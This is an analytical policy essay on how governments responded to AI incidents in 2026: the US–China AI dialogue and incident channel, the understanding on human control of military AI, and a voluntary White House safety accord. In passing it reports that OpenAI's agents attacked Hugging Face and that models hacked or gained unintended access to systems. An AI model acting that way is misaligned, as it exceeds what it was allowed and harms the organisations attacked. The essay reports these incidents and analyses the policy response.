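Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. The next day the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council published nearly the same text a day later but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November". Both called it the "next" exchange because their trade negotiators had already discussed AI a few days before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes those earlier talks.

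The two governments had planned the dialogue before the incidents. On 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the two AI superpowers are gonna start talking" (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). By 21 July, sources had told Reuters to expect talks in September, before Xi's visit (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). So the two countries would very probably have talked about AI in September anyway, and the incidents brought the dialogue forward by little or nothing.

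Bessent attributed the talks to the US lead in AI rather than to fear of an accident. He said the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China because it was ahead, and that it would not be having them if China had the lead.

It is harder to tell whether the incidents led to the warning channel. In May Bessent said the talks were meant to produce a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. By late September American and Chinese officials had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. We would expect that change if the July attack had influenced the agenda. But officials also had four months to develop their ideas, and rivals often begin with a warning system because it requires little of them. The incidents may well have made the channel more attractive, but there is no direct evidence that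 they caused it.

### What November produced

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Bessent had said the two sides would use the visit to advance the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The leaders discussed AI, and this may have been the exchange both governments had promised for November. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session.

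The main result was an understanding about military AI, which Bessent described to the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both versions. The second is much narrower, because many military decisions, such as whether to intercept one incoming drone, are not major operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, so outsiders can't tell which version the leaders accepted.

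This understanding also had a precedent from before the incidents. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The 2026 understanding covers more kinds of military action, but less of it is in writing.

Trump also said he and Xi had agreed to create some shared safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. These could be anything from the warning channel already planned to common tests for new models.

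Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It was also unclear what would count as an incident. An investor who spoke to AFP asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

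The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum setting up the Washington–Moscow hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It specified the equipment and the cable route, and the line opened that August. The United States and China announced their AI channel much sooner after the event that may have prompted it, but they had settled far less.

### The White House accord

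On 29 September Trump signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes what the companies promised:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, including in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
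- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The incidents probably shaped this text more than they shaped any other government response. The controls must also prevent models from hacking or gaining access to technical systems in unintended ways, which describes what went wrong in July fairly well. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the wording to incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed. There is also no sign that the White House had planned such an accord before July.

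The accord is domestic and voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The leaders of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The signatories would find it somewhat awkward to oppose a law requiring steps they had already accepted in public.

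### The four intervals

On 3 December, 140 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, there was still no known mandate to negotiate a binding agreement on AI in response to the incidents, so the first interval, from shock to mandate, had apparently not ended. That is too early to call slow by the standard of COVID-19. The same point in the pandemic was 18 June 2020, almost five months before Charles Michel proposed a treaty and 17 months before states agreed to negotiate one. The response to Chernobyl was faster, with experts having finished drafting both nuclear conventions after 140 days and governments adopting them 13 days later.

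The same intervals can be measured loosely for the US–China channel. Its mandate, if the May agreement to hold talks counts as one, came two months before the shock, and the Montreal Protocol's mandate also came before its shock. The leaders approved the channel on day 71. It has no legal text to enter into force, so the nearest equivalent is the day someone is ready to answer an alert. In November, Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two countries were establishing. Its practical effect would begin with the first real warning, and neither government has reported one.

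The commitment in the White House accord began the day the accord was adopted, because nobody had to ratify it. Its practical effect depends on when companies hire auditors and give them enough access to find problems.

### Two readings of the response

On a hopeful reading, governments moved quickly after incidents that did fairly little harm. Within about two months of the disclosures, the two leading AI powers had a dialogue, the first on AI under Trump's second administration, and had agreed in principle to warn each other. A president who opposed regulation had endorsed outside audits. The Security Council briefing and the accord were only six days apart, so AI had the attention of heads of government, which is scarce in Kingdon's account. The nuclear powers also began with a duty to warn after Chernobyl, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety followed eight years later. If the channel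 works, officials will get to know their counterparts before a more dangerous event.

On the sceptical reading, the incidents produced only talks and pledges, and the most important talks were coming anyway. Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

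Rivalry also continued during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The rule was binding but domestic, and it followed a scandal over suspected smuggling and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* covers both the rule and the summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm relations between the leaders but unresolved disputes over chips.

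Another promise from September suggests how long the details may take. China said after Xi's visit that the Chinese and American militaries were preparing a memorandum on preventing accidents. They have practised this kind of diplomacy for decades, but they were still working on the text in November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The newspaper also did not list AI among the main subjects of a joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders.

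The sceptical reading fits the dialogue better, because the summit calendar explains its timing. Trump and Xi were due to meet in December for the fourth time that year, so almost any event in 2026 would have come shortly before a meeting at which they could announce something. The hopeful reading is stronger for the White House accord and perhaps for the warning channel, where the incidents seem to have affected the content. The participants gave up little in either, as in most of the fast deals of spring 2020.

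### Why limited harm is a weak test

As far as is known, the incidents hurt nobody. A few organisations lost time and money, but most people noticed no effect, so the incidents hardly count as an AI emergency. Even if a large disaster would force governments to agree, that is no reason to expect incidents this small to do so.

The lack of a treaty after these incidents is only weak evidence that a large AI emergency would not lead to one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a large emergency would lead to a binding agreement. Suppose also that if it would, small incidents like these lead to one 2 per cent of the time, and if it would not, they never do. After seeing no agreement follow the incidents, this person should lower their estimate from 50 per cent to 49.5. The talks are not much stronger evidence that a large emergency would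 lead to an agreement, since they were likely either way.

The victims also drew different lessons from the incidents than advocates of restricting AI would. Delangue told the Security Council that "we were attacked by AI but, more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI", and argued for wider access to open models. This fits the prediction that AI attacks would increase demand for AI defences, and a larger attack could do the same.

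Finding the cause was also unusually easy. OpenAI used its own records to trace the attack to its agents within four days of Hugging Face's disclosure. In the main incident, one American company's agents had attacked another company based in the United States, so no government had to decide whether a rival had attacked it. Christopher LaRoche raised a harder case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted in The Straits Times. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the attack was not deliberate. Much greater harm in such a case could push the two governments towards an agreement, but it could also make each less willing to believe the other.
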